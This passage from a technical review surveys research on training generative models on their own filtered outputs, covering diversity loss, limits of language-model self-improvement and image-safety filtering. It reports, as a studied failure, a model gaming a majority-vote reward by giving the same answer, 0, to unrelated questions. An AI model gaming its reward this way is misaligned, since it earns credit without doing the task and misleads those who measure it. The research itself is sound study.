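The guarantee assumes that outputs outside the two regions become rarer in every round, which is false if some of them score well enough on both rewards. Suppose the regions are three units apart, each reward decides half the choices, and some compromise outputs fall 0.5 units short of the maximum on both rewards. If these outputs are rare at first, they become about 16 per cent more likely in the next round and eventually replace both regions. If they fell one unit short, they would die out.

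Falahati and colleagues showed this change in a simulation where each reward favoured points near its own centre. When the centres were far apart, the model kept two clusters, but when they were less than about 2 apart, it collapsed towards a compromise between them. Two clusters were easy to keep in this simulation because the researchers fitted a model with exactly two components from the tenth round onwards.

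They also repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment for 25 rounds, with up to five rewards that each favoured a different class. They measured class balance by entropy, which is zero when every image belongs to one class and 2.30 nats when ten classes are equally common. Raising e to the power of the entropy gives the equivalent number of equally common classes.

| Number of rewards, used equally often | Class entropy | Equivalent number of classes | FID |
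|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | 1.0 | 100.0 |
| 2 | 1.10 | 3.0 | 77.6 |
| 3 | 1.36 | 3.9 | 64.2 |
| 4 | 1.67 | 5.3 | 44.5 |
| 5 | 1.69 | 5.4 | 35.9 |

Each added reward improved both diversity and FID, but even five rewards kept the equivalent of only about half the classes. Random choice protects outputs that at least one reward favours, but a group that no reward favours can still disappear, and it does not return without real data.

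Unequal weights worked much less well. When one of two rewards decided 40 per cent of the choices, the entropy was 0.79, but at 30 per cent it was only 0.04, so nearly all the images belonged to one class. For well-separated regions, the theory predicts a 30–70 split, with an entropy of 0.61. Strong leakage could explain the collapse, because a gap of less than about 0.85 units would eliminate a preference that decides 30 per cent of the choices. Imperfect training that loses rare classes could also explain it.

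The method also helped with learned rewards, which don't simply favour one class. The researchers used PickScore and ImageReward, which predict people's preferences, and a model that predicts aesthetic ratings. The FID was roughly 60 to 72 after training with one reward, 52 to 58 with two, and about 44 with all three.

In one test, the language model Qwen-2.5-1.5B trained for 30 rounds, each time on answers selected from 500 of its own. Selecting only for helpfulness made the model less safe, and selecting only for safety made it less helpful. Selecting for one or the other with equal probability kept both at competitive levels. It also kept the wording more varied, with about 60 per cent of two-word sequences distinct, compared with 47 to 49 per cent when selecting for either alone.

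### Keeping variety in current image generators

Developers often fine-tune image generators with reinforcement learning instead of separate rounds of filtering and training. A common method, GRPO, generates a group of pictures for each prompt and makes those with above-average rewards more likely. Developers often add a divergence penalty to keep the model from concentrating on the highest-reward pictures.

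In *Beyond the Dirac Delta*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) explain why the penalty often fails to preserve variety in practice. Training estimates the penalty only from pictures that the current model generates. Once the model stops producing a certain kind of picture, that kind no longer appears in the estimate, so nothing pushes the model to produce it again.

Their method, DRIFT, makes three changes to training:

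- For each prompt, it generates twice as many pictures as it needs and trains on the half that form the closest group. This removes pictures with extreme rewards, which would otherwise make the model concentrate too quickly.
- It adds random noise to the numerical representation of the prompt, mainly in the early steps of generation, which determine a picture's overall layout.
- It gives each picture a bonus for differing from the others in its group. The bonus has an upper limit, because broken pictures can also look very different.

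At the same reward, training on the most similar pictures preserved 9 to 31 per cent more diversity, depending on the measure, than training on pictures whose rewards differed more. Prompt noise helped when the researchers added it during training, but had no noticeable effect when they added it only at the end.

The table gives results for two versions of Stable Diffusion, an open image generator, with PickScore as the reward. DreamSim diversity measures how different the pictures look from one another, and recall measures how much of the original model's range remains.

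| Model | Training | Reward | DreamSim diversity | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | none | 0.27 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| | GRPO | 0.59 | 0.38 | 0.20 |
| | GRPO with penalty | 0.55 | 0.42 | 0.29 |
| | DRIFT | 0.92 | 0.57 | 0.30 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | none | 0.17 | 0.65 | 1.00 |
| | GRPO | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.07 |
| | GRPO with penalty | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.08 |
| | DRIFT | 0.91 | 0.47 | 0.17 |

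DRIFT achieved a much higher reward than ordinary GRPO while losing less diversity. Measured by DreamSim, it kept about three quarters of the original models' diversity. However, DRIFT also uses DreamSim to calculate its bonus, so recall is the more independent test. DRIFT kept less than a third of the older model's recall and about a sixth of the newer one's. For the older model, this was hardly better than GRPO with a penalty.

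Liu and colleagues also state that the bonus can't change which model is optimal, but their own calculation contradicts this. Over a whole generation, the bonus adds up to a reward for the diversity of the finished pictures, and such a reward generally changes the optimum. The change is useful if the old optimum was a single picture repeated for every request.

Another way to protect variety is to leave the generator unchanged. Kim, Kim and Ye (2026), in *Learning Noise Optimization for Reward Alignment in Few-Step Generative Models*, train a separate network to adjust the random noise from which each picture starts. The method, LeNO, moves the noise in a direction that should raise the reward, adds a little fresh randomness and restores the noise to its original overall size. The divergence between the adjusted noise and ordinary noise is then at most

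$$\frac{\eta^2}{2\sigma^2}\,\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\mu\rVert^2,$$

where μ is the correction that the network predicts, η scales it, and σ is the amount of fresh randomness. Because the generator is fixed, the distribution of pictures can't diverge further than the distribution of noise. Training penalises large corrections and so limits both.

The researchers tested SDXL-Turbo, a fast text-to-image model, on 100 new prompts with eight pictures each. After 800 training steps with an aesthetic reward, the pictures for each prompt kept 99.2 per cent of their original diversity by one measure and 99.7 per cent by another. Versions trained on PickScore and ImageReward kept at least 99.5 per cent. These figures measure only variety within a prompt, not whether pictures for different prompts became more alike or whether any group became rarer.

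The aesthetic gain was also small, from 6.12 to 6.18, and so was unlikely to reduce diversity much. Diversity fell when Kim and colleagues applied LeNO to a generator of protein structures, where the improvement was larger. The share of structures for which their test found a suitable amino-acid sequence rose from 15 to 31 per cent, while the average similarity between structures rose from 0.34 to 0.38.

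## What do language models gain from the loop, and when do the gains end?

In mathematics and programming, a filter can check answers against an answer key or test cases instead of scoring how good they look. This check is nearly exact, so it avoids most of the damage that a biased filter does. There is no answer key for taste, or for safety, where the same paragraph about poisons may be harmful in one conversation and useful in another.

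However, the check covers only the final answer, which can be right even when the reasoning is wrong. Suppose a model reasons soundly on 40 per cent of a set of yes-or-no questions and guesses on the rest. Half of the guesses are right, so 30 of every 70 solutions that pass the filter are lucky. If every round uses new questions, half of the guesses still fail each time, and the share of sound reasoning rises to 57, 73 and 84 per cent over three rounds. If the questions stay the same, the model can memorise the lucky solutions, which then pass every time. A guess is much less likely to pass when the answer is a whole number between 0 and 999. The survey *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026) cites a proof that STaR can still reach the best possible model when some wrong reasoning steps enter the training data, provided the original model is good enough.

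### When the model marks its own answers

Many problems come without an answer key, so the model has to judge its own answers. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measured how much this can help. They defined the generation-verification gap as

$$\mathrm{gap}(f,g)=J(f_g)-J(f),$$

where J is accuracy, f is the model that writes the answers, and f_g is the distribution of those answers that remain after a judge g has filtered them. In self-improvement, f and g are the same model. For example, 53.2 per cent of Qwen-1.5 7B's answers to grade-school mathematics problems were right. Keeping only the answers that the model itself judged correct raised this by 4.1 points. If fine-tuning reproduces the filtered distribution to within an error ε, a round improves accuracy by at least the gap minus ε.

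The gap depends on the task. On trivia questions it was below one point, probably because recognising a correct fact takes the same knowledge as recalling it. Small sudoku puzzles are easy to check by rule, but only the largest models benefited from checking their own solutions. Qwen-2 72B solved 8.8 per cent of the puzzles, and filtering added 17.0 points. *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026) also found a minimum level of ability. On logic puzzles, self-training raised a 1-billion-parameter model's accuracy only from 7.8 to 8.4 per cent, while a 4-billion-parameter model improved by 31 per cent relative to its starting score. The loop was useful only when starting accuracy was at least about 30 per cent.

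Song and colleagues then ran the loop on four Qwen-1.5 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. The gap shrank to almost nothing within two or three rounds on grade-school problems and within four on harder ones, at a similar rate for all four models. Some of the first round's improvement came from the two smaller models learning to put their answers in the required format, not from better mathematics.

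A gap of zero means that the filter now accepts wrong answers as readily as right ones, not that all the answers are correct. The pass@k scores, which measure how often at least one of k attempts is right, rose for small k and fell for large k. To see how this can happen, suppose that on 60 per cent of problems, 70 per cent of a model's answers are right. On each of the other problems, only 30 per cent are right and the rest are the same wrong answer. If the loop makes the model always give its most common answer, single-try accuracy rises from 54 to 60 per cent, but the chance of at least one right answer in eight attempts falls from 98 to 60 per cent.

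To find out why pass@k fell, Song and colleagues replaced the 7-billion-parameter model's own judgement with an answer key, and pass@k no longer fell. The loss therefore came from wrong answers that the filter had accepted. Using the stronger 72-billion-parameter model as the judge did not prevent it.

### Sharpening and its limits

*Self-Improvement in Language Models* (2024) defines sharpening as any process that shifts a model towards the answers it already rates most highly. Sharpening can bring gains because a model may rate a good answer highly but seldom produce it. It works only to the extent that the model's ratings are accurate.

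Majority voting is a simple form of sharpening. The model answers each question many times, and training rewards the answers that match the most common one. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that this drives the probability of the model's most likely answer towards 1, whether or not the answer is correct.

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) tested majority voting as the source of reward in a long run of reinforcement learning. Each small training step used 16 problems, with 32 answers to each. On a set of 17,398 competition problems, test accuracy at first rose about as fast as with the true answers. It peaked at about twice its starting level after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, while training with the true answers kept improving the model. During the collapse, the reward and the divergence from the original model both rose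 sharply. The model had begun to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every question.

*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a model that correctly calculated that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sugar, then gave 0 as its final answer. It also answered 0 to an unrelated problem about a spinning wheel, and received the full reward because all its attempts agreed. The proof about majority voting treats each question separately, but a network uses the same weights for every question, so it can easily make its attempts agree by giving the same answer to all of them.

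### Higher accuracy, less variety

An answer key rules out this kind of collapse, but Wu, Li and Liu (2024) found in *Progress or Regress?* that other abilities could decline even as accuracy rose. They trained LLaMA-2-7B, Mistral-7B and LLaMA-3-8B on common-sense questions, two sets of mathematics problems and short programming tasks. After an initial round of training on the datasets' own solutions, each model wrote 50 answers per question in each later round. Wu and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on the correct answers, trained it to prefer correct answers to incorrect ones (direct preference optimisation, or DPO), or alternated between the two methods.

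The table shows Mistral-7B's single-try accuracy after the initial round and its best accuracy in any later round.

| Task | After the initial round | Fine-tuning | DPO | Alternating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common-sense questions | 73.4 | 77.8 | 79.9 | 79.6 |
| Grade-school mathematics | 61.8 | 68.9 | 71.0 | 72.8 |
| Competition mathematics | 11.6 | 15.4 | 15.3 | 17.6 |
| Programming | 35.2 | 35.8 | 37.0 | 36.4 |

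Accuracy generally levelled off or fell slightly after four or five rounds. Wu and colleagues suggest using fine-tuning alone when no more than half of the first model's sampled answers are correct, and a method that includes DPO otherwise. This rule matches the best method in 11 of their 12 combinations of model and task. The exception is Mistral-7B on competition mathematics, where alternating fine-tuning with DPO worked best even though only 14 per cent of sampled answers were correct.

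Wu and colleagues also looked at the problems that later models solved and the first model had failed. The first Mistral model solved nearly all of them when given up to 64 attempts at each. The researchers concluded that the loop had mostly taught the model to select answers it could already produce. The evidence is stronger for mathematics than for the common-sense questions, because those are multiple-choice and 64 random guesses would almost certainly include the right answer.

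The Mistral model's solutions, both correct and incorrect, also became more alike in wording, meaning and equations. Song and colleagues found no loss of diversity with an answer key, but they measured only whether at least one attempt was right. A model that solves every problem in exactly one way would score perfectly on that measure. Under perfect learning, correct solutions would keep their original proportions, so the loss of variety probably came from limited samples and imperfect training.

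To see how the models handled less familiar problems, Wu and colleagues trained them on grade-school mathematics and tested them on algebra problems from the competition set. Accuracy fell over the rounds with fine-tuning and with alternating between fine-tuning and DPO. It rose with DPO alone, but mainly on the easier problems, and the relative gap in accuracy between the easiest and hardest levels widened.

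### Do newer models improve for longer?

The models in both 2024 studies are now old, but newer ones have shown the same pattern. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, ran six self-training methods for 15 rounds on Qwen3-4B-Base. Accuracy rose, levelled off and then declined with all six. In one of these methods, R-Zero, the model writes its own problems and treats its most common answer as correct. Wang and colleagues tested it on 500 separate mathematics problems, with eight attempts at each:

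| Round | Single-try accuracy (%) | At least one of eight right (%) | Different correct solutions per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 41.6 | 73.8 | 2.7 |
| 4 | 43.0 | 75.4 | 2.6 |
| 8 | 38.3 | 68.6 | 2.1 |
| 15 | 28.9 | 55.6 | 1.4 |

By the end, the model produced fewer different correct solutions, both because it produced fewer correct solutions overall and because they were less varied. At round 4, about 77 per cent of the correct solutions to a problem differed from one another, compared with 61 per cent at round 15. Continuing for 11 rounds after the peak left the model much worse than it had been at round 2.

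Performance can also decline in loops with answer keys. In *Better, Faster* (2026), a small model trained on medical exam questions with STaR or ReST-EM first improved and then got worse within five rounds. The researchers suspect it overfitted to easy questions, which supply most of the correct answers. A method that collected more correct answers to hard questions kept improving the model through all five rounds, though by less each time. *ImProver 2* (2026), which trains a model to rewrite mathematical proofs in a better form, made most of its gains in the first two or three rounds. The researchers think the model had by then learned the most common and useful rewrites.

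Training several models together doesn't remove the limit either. *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (2026) trained three models using one another's answers, and their gains shrank after the first few passes through the data.

### Comparing each model with the one before

For open-ended requests, a judge can assess whether each round's model gives better answers than the previous round's. *Latent Principle Discovery for Language Model Self-Improvement* (Ramji, Naseem and Fernandez Astudillo, 2025) used this test on a loop in which models learn to revise their own answers. The model first answers a prompt. It then receives a reference answer from an existing dataset and proposes a principle for improvement, such as directness. It rewrites its answer using that principle, without seeing the reference again. The filter keeps the rewrite closest to the reference, if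 it is closer than the first answer. Fine-tuning then teaches the model the whole sequence.

A separate language model judged answers to 541 test prompts. The table shows how often it preferred each new model's answers to the previous model's. A rate of 50 per cent is a tie.

| Round | Llama-3.1-8B | Granite-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65.6% | 65.1% | 68.2% |
| 2 | 58.2% | 62.3% | 61.2% |
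| 3 | 54.3% | 58.0% | 63.4% |
| 4 | 49.4% | 47.9% | 60.8% |

In round 4, Llama and Granite narrowly lost to their previous versions, while Qwen still won. With 541 prompts, the sampling error is about two percentage points, so both losses could be ties. But Llama and Granite also scored lower in that round on AlpacaEval, a test of general chat answers. Llama's score fell from 35.6 to 33.4 and Granite's from 39.8 to 38.4.

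Qwen improved less than its win rate against its previous version suggests. In round 4, its AlpacaEval score rose by only 0.4 points, and its win rate against the original model rose from 72.5 to just 73.4 per cent. A model can therefore beat its previous version fairly often while making little further progress over the original.

Every round of this loop added new information through new prompts and reference answers, but the gains still ended quickly for two of the three models. The filter measured word overlap with a reference, as in the news summarisation experiment, and this captures only part of what makes an answer good. The first round also used 50,000 prompts and each later round only 10,000, whereas according to the theory in *Spend Wisely* it is better to increase the number of samples. Ramji and colleagues did not test whether either choice ended the gains.

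### When does a check add new information?

An answer key gives the model information that it may lack, but a fixed set of problems eventually stops being informative. If a share p of the answers to a problem passes, each check provides on average

$$-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits of information. This is 1 bit when half the answers pass, 0.29 bits when 95 per cent pass, and zero when all or none do. A loop therefore learns little from problems that the model nearly always solves and nothing from those it never solves.

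Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) analyse the loop in *A Task-Centric Theory for Iterative Self-Improvement with Easy-to-Hard Curricula*. A better model produces more answers that pass the filter, which gives the next round more training data and helps the gains continue until they level off. Liu and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, moving from easy to hard problems gives better guarantees than training on a fixed mixture.

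New problems can keep the checks informative, and the model can write them itself if a filter ensures that they make sense. In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) had a model write short Python programs and predict their output. Before training, 14 per cent of its predictions were right. In the stable runs, a filter admitted a program only if it ran successfully and gave the same output twice. Accuracy then reached 71 per cent when the reward used the true outputs, and 67 per cent even when the reward measured only agreement among the model's own answers. Without the filter, accuracy fell below 1 per cent with every type of reward.

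A good check on the questions can thus matter more than one on the answers, partly because some Python programs have no single correct output. When Pu and colleagues switched to a simple language in which every program has one definite output, training with the true outputs no longer collapsed without the filter, but it didn't clearly improve the model. Rewarding agreement still led to collapse. Sound questions are not always enough, since majority voting also collapsed on the competition problems that Shafayat and colleagues used. Even the stable loops reached a limit when the model ran out of new kinds of programs to write.

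Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, made the gains last for 200 rounds. They started with 3,323 mathematical statements and a 7-billion-parameter model that writes proofs in Lean, a language in which a program can check every step, so a right answer can't rest on an invalid argument. In each round, one copy of the model wrote an easier, related problem for each statement that was still unproved. Another copy attempted eight proofs of every statement and every new problem, then trained on its correct proofs of the ones it had solved in at most half of its attempts. A third copy, the guide, scored the new problems for relevance and clarity.

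The copy that wrote the problems was rewarded most for problems that were hard but solvable and that the guide rated highly. After about 6.3 million attempted proofs, the loop had proved more of the statements than a related model with 671 billion parameters could prove in four attempts per statement. It also did better than drawing many more proofs from the original model, and eventually proved almost 10 per cent of the 1,346 statements that the best loop without new problems never proved. These results are evidence that the loop did more than sharpen the original model. The main measure can't fall because it counts every statement proved so far, but the share that the current model could prove in eight attempts also rose steadily.

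Bailey and colleagues then removed parts of the method to see which ones mattered:

- Without the unproved statements as a starting point, and without the guide, the model wrote many difficult problems, but training on them was no better than having no new problems at all.
- Without the guide alone, more than 80 per cent of the new problems eventually had long conclusions joined by "or". There were more solvable problems than before, but they were less useful.
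- When the problem writer stopped learning, the prover soon mastered the kinds of problem it produced, and the supply of useful problems shrank.
- With a training method that made the prover's attempts too similar, it solved most problems either every time or never. The problem writer then received almost no reward and stopped improving.

The guide itself made a modest difference. From fitted curves, Bailey and colleagues estimate that the loop would eventually prove 67.1 per cent of the statements with the guide and 65.5 per cent without it, and they treat differences below 1.1 points with caution. Starting from unproved statements made a larger difference. Those statements came from outside the loop, so the model had unsolved problems that it didn't have to invent.

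## Does filtering for safety make an image generator safer with each round?

An image generator's safety filter is usually a classifier that scores how unsafe a picture looks, or a person who labels it. Either can reject harmless pictures and accept harmful ones. A simple calculation shows how the first round can bring most of the safety gain while later rounds mainly remove harmless pictures.

### An example with four kinds of picture

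The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose 80 per cent of a model's pictures are ordinary and 10 per cent are acceptable but borderline, such as medical images, artistic nudes and war reporting. Another 8 per cent are unsafe in ways the filter recognises, and 2 per cent are unsafe in ways it doesn't. The filter passes 98 per cent of the ordinary pictures, 60 per cent of the borderline ones, 10 per cent of the recognised unsafe ones and 98 per cent of the unrecognised ones. Each round multiplies every share by its pass rate, then rescales the shares to total 100 per cent.

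| Rounds completed | Ordinary | Borderline | Unsafe, recognised | Unsafe, unrecognised | All unsafe | Share the filter would reject |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 10% | 8% | 2% | 10% | 12.8% |
| 1 | 89.9% | 6.9% | 0.9% | 2.2% | 3.2% | 5.4% |
| 2 | 93.2% | 4.4% | 0.1% | 2.3% | 2.4% | 3.7% |
| 3 | 94.9% | 2.7% | 0.01% | 2.4% | 2.4% | 3.0% |

The unrecognised unsafe pictures become slightly more common because they pass the filter as often as ordinary ones and take up part of the share that the rejected pictures lose. Their share never rises above 2.44 per cent, but more rounds never reduce it.

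The first round lowers the share of unsafe pictures by 6.8 percentage points and the share of borderline pictures by 3.1. The third round lowers the unsafe share by only 0.04 points but the borderline share by another 1.6. A developer who measured safety with the same filter would not notice that the third round mainly reduces the borderline share, because the overall share of rejected pictures keeps falling. Unsafe pictures make up 56 per cent of the rejected pictures at the start but less than 2 per cent after three rounds.

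The shares keep changing after the first round only if the filter is noisy or the model learns types of picture rather than exact pictures, and so generates new borderline ones to be filtered. If the filter always treated the same picture the same way and the model learned the filtered set perfectly, all the change would happen in the first round, as with any threshold filter.

If prompts for medical images stay on the list, a text-to-image model still has to draw something for them. The loss can then take the form of over-sanitisation, with pictures that lack whatever the filter tends to reject. (Refusing the whole request is a separate problem.)

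### One pass over the training data of DALL·E 2

A safety filter can also change a dataset in ways unrelated to safety. OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations*, from 2022, describes how the company used classifiers to remove violent and sexual images from hundreds of millions of captioned pictures before training its image generator. The company set the thresholds to catch nearly all the bad images and accepted many false alarms. The filters removed about 5 per cent of the dataset, and most of the removed images did not violate the company's content policy.

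The classifiers used only the images, so OpenAI could use the captions to check what else the filtering had removed. The word "woman" had become 14 per cent less frequent and "man" 6 per cent less frequent. The company also compared two versions of an earlier generator, GLIDE. For the prompt "a ceo", the version trained on unfiltered data produced more men than women, and the version trained on filtered data produced almost only men. OpenAI suggested two causes. The original data may have shown women in sexualised contexts more often than men, and the classifiers may have been biased.

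This filter ran only once, over existing images, but it lowered the ratio of "woman" to "man" by 8.5 per cent. If a loop filtered its own outputs at the same two pass rates each round, an even split between women and men would become 48 to 52 after one round, 39 to 61 after five and 29 to 71 after ten. This is an extrapolation, and a real loop could change faster or more slowly.

OpenAI corrected the imbalance by giving some of the remaining images more weight in training. A second classifier estimated the probability P that an image came from the unfiltered dataset rather than the filtered one, and the image's weight was

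$$w=\frac{P}{1-P}.$$

An image with P = 0.8 counted four times. The company kept this classifier simple so that it would pick up broad categories of image instead of learning the filter's exact rule. With the weights, the frequencies of both words were within about 1 per cent of their original values. A developer could weight samples the same way in each round of a loop by comparing the accepted samples with all the samples.

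The company justified its strict thresholds by arguing that it is easier to teach a model something new later than to make it forget. But when a model is repeatedly trained on its own outputs, a kind of picture that has disappeared can return only with outside data. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* reports that using less selective filters for this next version of the generator enlarged the training set and reduced the bias against generating women.

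### Early experiments with repeated safety training

The first experiments on image generators, in 2023, used early versions of Stable Diffusion. Their figures are now mainly of historical interest, but they show what can happen when safety training continues for a long time.

In *Using Human Feedback to Fine-tune Diffusion Models without Any Reward Model*, Yang, Tao and colleagues (2023) used people as the filter for ten rounds. Each round, they generated 1,000 pictures from 14 suggestive prompts, such as "provocative art" and "ambiguous beauty". One person marked the unsafe pictures and another checked the labels. Training then made the unmarked pictures more likely and the marked ones less likely. By the end, the model consistently produced safe pictures for prompts of this kind.

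Yang and colleagues reported neither FID nor prompt fidelity for this run, so we don't know whether this improvement made the images worse in other ways. Their method penalises divergence from a reference model, but each round's model became the reference for the next, so the penalty didn't directly limit how far the final model could drift from the original.

The method also learns from the rejected pictures, which an ordinary filter discards. In a separate experiment on prompt fidelity, the same team found that fine-tuning only on the preferred pictures raised the ImageReward score from 0.04 to 0.08, while the full method raised it to 0.27. A generator fine-tuned only on its safe pictures might therefore need more rounds to become equally safe.

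In self-distillation, a model usually learns to reproduce, without some extra context, what it would have produced with that context. Kim, Jung and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Safe Self-Distillation of Internet-Scale Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, reversed the idea by teaching a model to treat the prompt "nudity" like an empty prompt. The training minimises

$$\lVert \epsilon(z,\text{“nudity”})-\epsilon(z,\text{no prompt})\rVert^2,$$

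where z is a half-finished picture and ε is the model's estimate of the noise in it. Training changes only the first estimate and holds the second fixed as the target. The half-finished pictures come from a running average of the model's past weights, which still responds to the word "nudity" for a while after the newest weights have stopped. The model thus supplies its own bad examples, with no dataset and no filter.

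Kim and colleagues tested the running average on 5,000 pictures from prompts that combined a country's name with the word "body". They also used captions of everyday photographs and I2P, a public collection of prompts that tend to produce harmful pictures. The CLIP score measures how closely a picture matches its caption.

| Model | Nudity, "body" prompts | Inappropriate pictures, I2P prompts | FID | CLIP score |
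|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 74.2% | 24.4% | 21.3 | 0.277 |
| Nudity removed | 1.7% | not reported | 15.4 | 0.267 |
| 20 harmful concepts removed | 12.6% | 5.0% | 15.1 | 0.256 |

Targeting 20 concepts at once left more than seven times as much nudity as targeting nudity alone. FID improved in both cases, but the pictures matched their captions less closely.

Longer training kept lowering the measured unsafe rate, which was almost zero after 2,000 steps. But by 1,500 steps, few of the pictures the classifier still flagged were actually unsafe, so a loop that filtered with this classifier would have been rejecting mostly harmless pictures, as in the later rounds of the four-group example.

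When Kim and colleagues kept training after the concept was gone, the model sometimes drew geometric patterns or plain backgrounds unrelated to the prompt. This happened mostly with the newest weights rather than their running average. Because these pictures are safe, the problem doesn't show up in the unsafe rate. The researchers recommend looking at pictures from intermediate stages of training.

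### Safer pictures with something missing

Over-sanitisation is harder to notice than a blank background because the picture may look good and still fit the prompt. In *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*, Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Stable Diffusion directly on the score of a classifier for sexual and other unsafe content. The prompt "swimsuit" had mostly produced people wearing swimsuits, but after fine-tuning it produced swimsuits laid flat.

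Clark and colleagues present this as a good use of the method, since the prompt is ambiguous and the flat garment is the safer reading. The prompt doesn't mention a person, and the picture would pass a test that only checked for a swimsuit. But someone who wanted to see a swimsuit being worn would now have to ask for a person explicitly, and the researchers did not report whether that still worked. They also gave no figures, so this example of over-sanitisation doesn't show how common the problem is.

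Another of their experiments deliberately trained a model to leave people out of its pictures. The reward penalised any person that an object detector found in pictures of a farmers' market. Most of the original pictures had people in the background, while the trained model's pictures contained only vegetables. If a safety filter tends to reject pictures of people in general, it could unintentionally have a similar effect.

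Safety training can also damage pictures that have nothing to do with forbidden material. Yousaf, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of High Utility in Safety Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, retested several safety methods with TIFA, the question-based benchmark for prompt fidelity. One method, DES, retrains the part of the generator that turns prompts into numerical representations, so that those of unsafe prompts end up far from the prompts' original meaning. FID improved from 17.23 to 16.23 and the CLIP score fell only from 26.5 to 25.5, but the TIFA score fell from 76.3 to 71.6. The drop was largest for prompts about food, at 13 per cent. With another method, AdvUnlearn, the TIFA score was only 63.1.

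To find the cause, Yousaf and colleagues measured the spread of the model's representations of harmless prompts. It fell to 80 per cent of the original after training with DES and to 72 per cent with AdvUnlearn. Each prompt's nearest neighbours also changed. In the original model, "three golden retrievers" should be close to "three dogs" and far from "cat". If safety training blurs these distinctions, the model can still produce an attractive picture but may get the number, colour or kind of object wrong.

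Among the prompt categories tested with DES, those whose representations had moved closest together lost the most fidelity (a correlation of −0.86). The correlation doesn't prove that the change in representations caused the loss, but an experiment supports that explanation. When the researchers added training terms that preserved the representations' spread and neighbours, the model's TIFA score was 75.4, almost as high as the original model's. Attempts to make this model produce unsafe pictures succeeded 1.2 per cent of the time, compared with 67.6 per cent for the original.

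These results cast doubt on safety studies that report only FID and CLIP scores. The 2023 self-distillation experiment showed the same pattern, with a better FID and a slightly lower CLIP score, so its model may have lost prompt fidelity in ways those scores did not detect.

### How much usefulness does safety cost?

Kumar, Deria and colleagues (2026), in *SafeDiffusion-R1*, studied the trade-off with the reinforcement-learning method GRPO. Their reward measures how closely a picture matches its prompt, using a model that represents pictures and text as vectors in the same space. For an unsafe prompt, such a reward would favour unsafe pictures. The researchers therefore replace the prompt's vector z with

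$$z'=\frac{z+\alpha v}{\lVert z+\alpha v\rVert},$$

where v points from a set of unsafe phrases towards a set of safe ones, and α, set to 0.5, controls the size of the shift. The generator still receives the original prompt, but training rewards it for drawing something closer to a harmless version.

They compared this with simpler rewards on prompts meant to produce nudity. The unsafe score comes from a nudity classifier.

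| Reward | Unsafe score | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.99 | 90.9 | 27.1 |
| Penalty for matching unsafe prompts, no harmless prompts | 0.018 | 167.5 | 23.3 |
| Same kind of penalty, plus reward for matching 7,000 harmless prompts | 0.246 | 99.6 | 28.8 |
| Shifted prompt, with 7,000 harmless prompts | 0.002 | 98.5 | 28.7 |

With the penalty alone, the model learned to produce blurred, structureless pictures that matched no prompt. Its unsafe score was far better than the third-row model's, but it was useless as an image generator. The shifted reward gave the lowest unsafe score without this damage, though its FID was still worse than the original model's.

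On I2P's 4,703 prompts, the main version reduced detected nude body parts from 646 to 31 and the share of inappropriate pictures from 48.9 to 18.1 per cent. On captions of everyday photographs, FID worsened from 37.4 to 52.3. Kumar and colleagues attribute this to training on generated pictures, and argue that it reflects a change of style more than a loss of quality. The CLIP score hardly changed, but the 2026 TIFA results are a reason not to rely on that.

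A more detailed test supports their view. On GenEval, which checks the number, colour and position of objects, the score rose from 42.1 to 47.8 per cent. However, the training included more than 7,100 prompts similar to GenEval's, and without them the score rose only to 44.1. The gain was also uneven, with accuracy at counting objects falling slightly from 31.6 to 30.0 per cent. The outcome depended heavily on which phrases defined "safe". With one longer and more varied list, the GenEval score fell to 10.8.

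Another version, which penalised unsafe content without using safe phrases, had the fewest nudity detections, at 15. But 33.4 per cent of its pictures were inappropriate, almost twice the main version's 18.1 per cent. The paper's abstract gives the 15 detections and the 18.1 per cent together, although no single version achieved both. A developer who measured only nudity would have chosen the version that was less safe overall.

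In the main version, training on unsafe prompts about nudity also reduced other kinds of harmful content. Inappropriate pictures fell from 46.3 to 17.3 per cent for prompts about violence and from 47.9 to 15.9 per cent for self-harm. This differs from the four-group example, where unrecognised content never becomes rarer. A real network can generalise from one kind of unsafe picture to another, but the reward's safe phrases also contributed here, since they included "a non-violent, non-sexual image" and one that ruled out gore and weapons. The smallest improvements were for harassment and illegal activity, which the phrases did not mention. Hateful content, also unmentioned, still fell by nearly two thirds, so the phrases can't explain all of the improvement.

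Kumar and colleagues used Stable Diffusion 1.4, so their results are easy to compare with those of older methods but don't show how well their method would work on current generators.

### Later fine-tuning can undo a safety edit

A safe model may not stay safe when its developer trains it for something else. In *How Robust is Model Editing after Fine-Tuning?*, He, Liu and colleagues (2025) edited Stable Diffusion 1.4 to remove unsafe content, then fine-tuned it on 1,220 captioned pictures in the style of the manga series *Naruto*. People judged one picture for each of 50 prompts. LoRA and DoRA are forms of fine-tuning that use fewer computing resources because they train only a small number of added weights. "Blocked" pictures are those that Stable Diffusion's built-in filter replaced with a black image.

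| Model | Safe | Unsafe | Undecided | Blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 28 | 10 | 4 | 8 |
| After the safety edit | 36 | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| Edit, then LoRA | 31 | 11 | 4 | 4 |
| Edit, then DoRA | 42 | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| Edit, then full fine-tuning | 39 | 8 | 3 | 0 |

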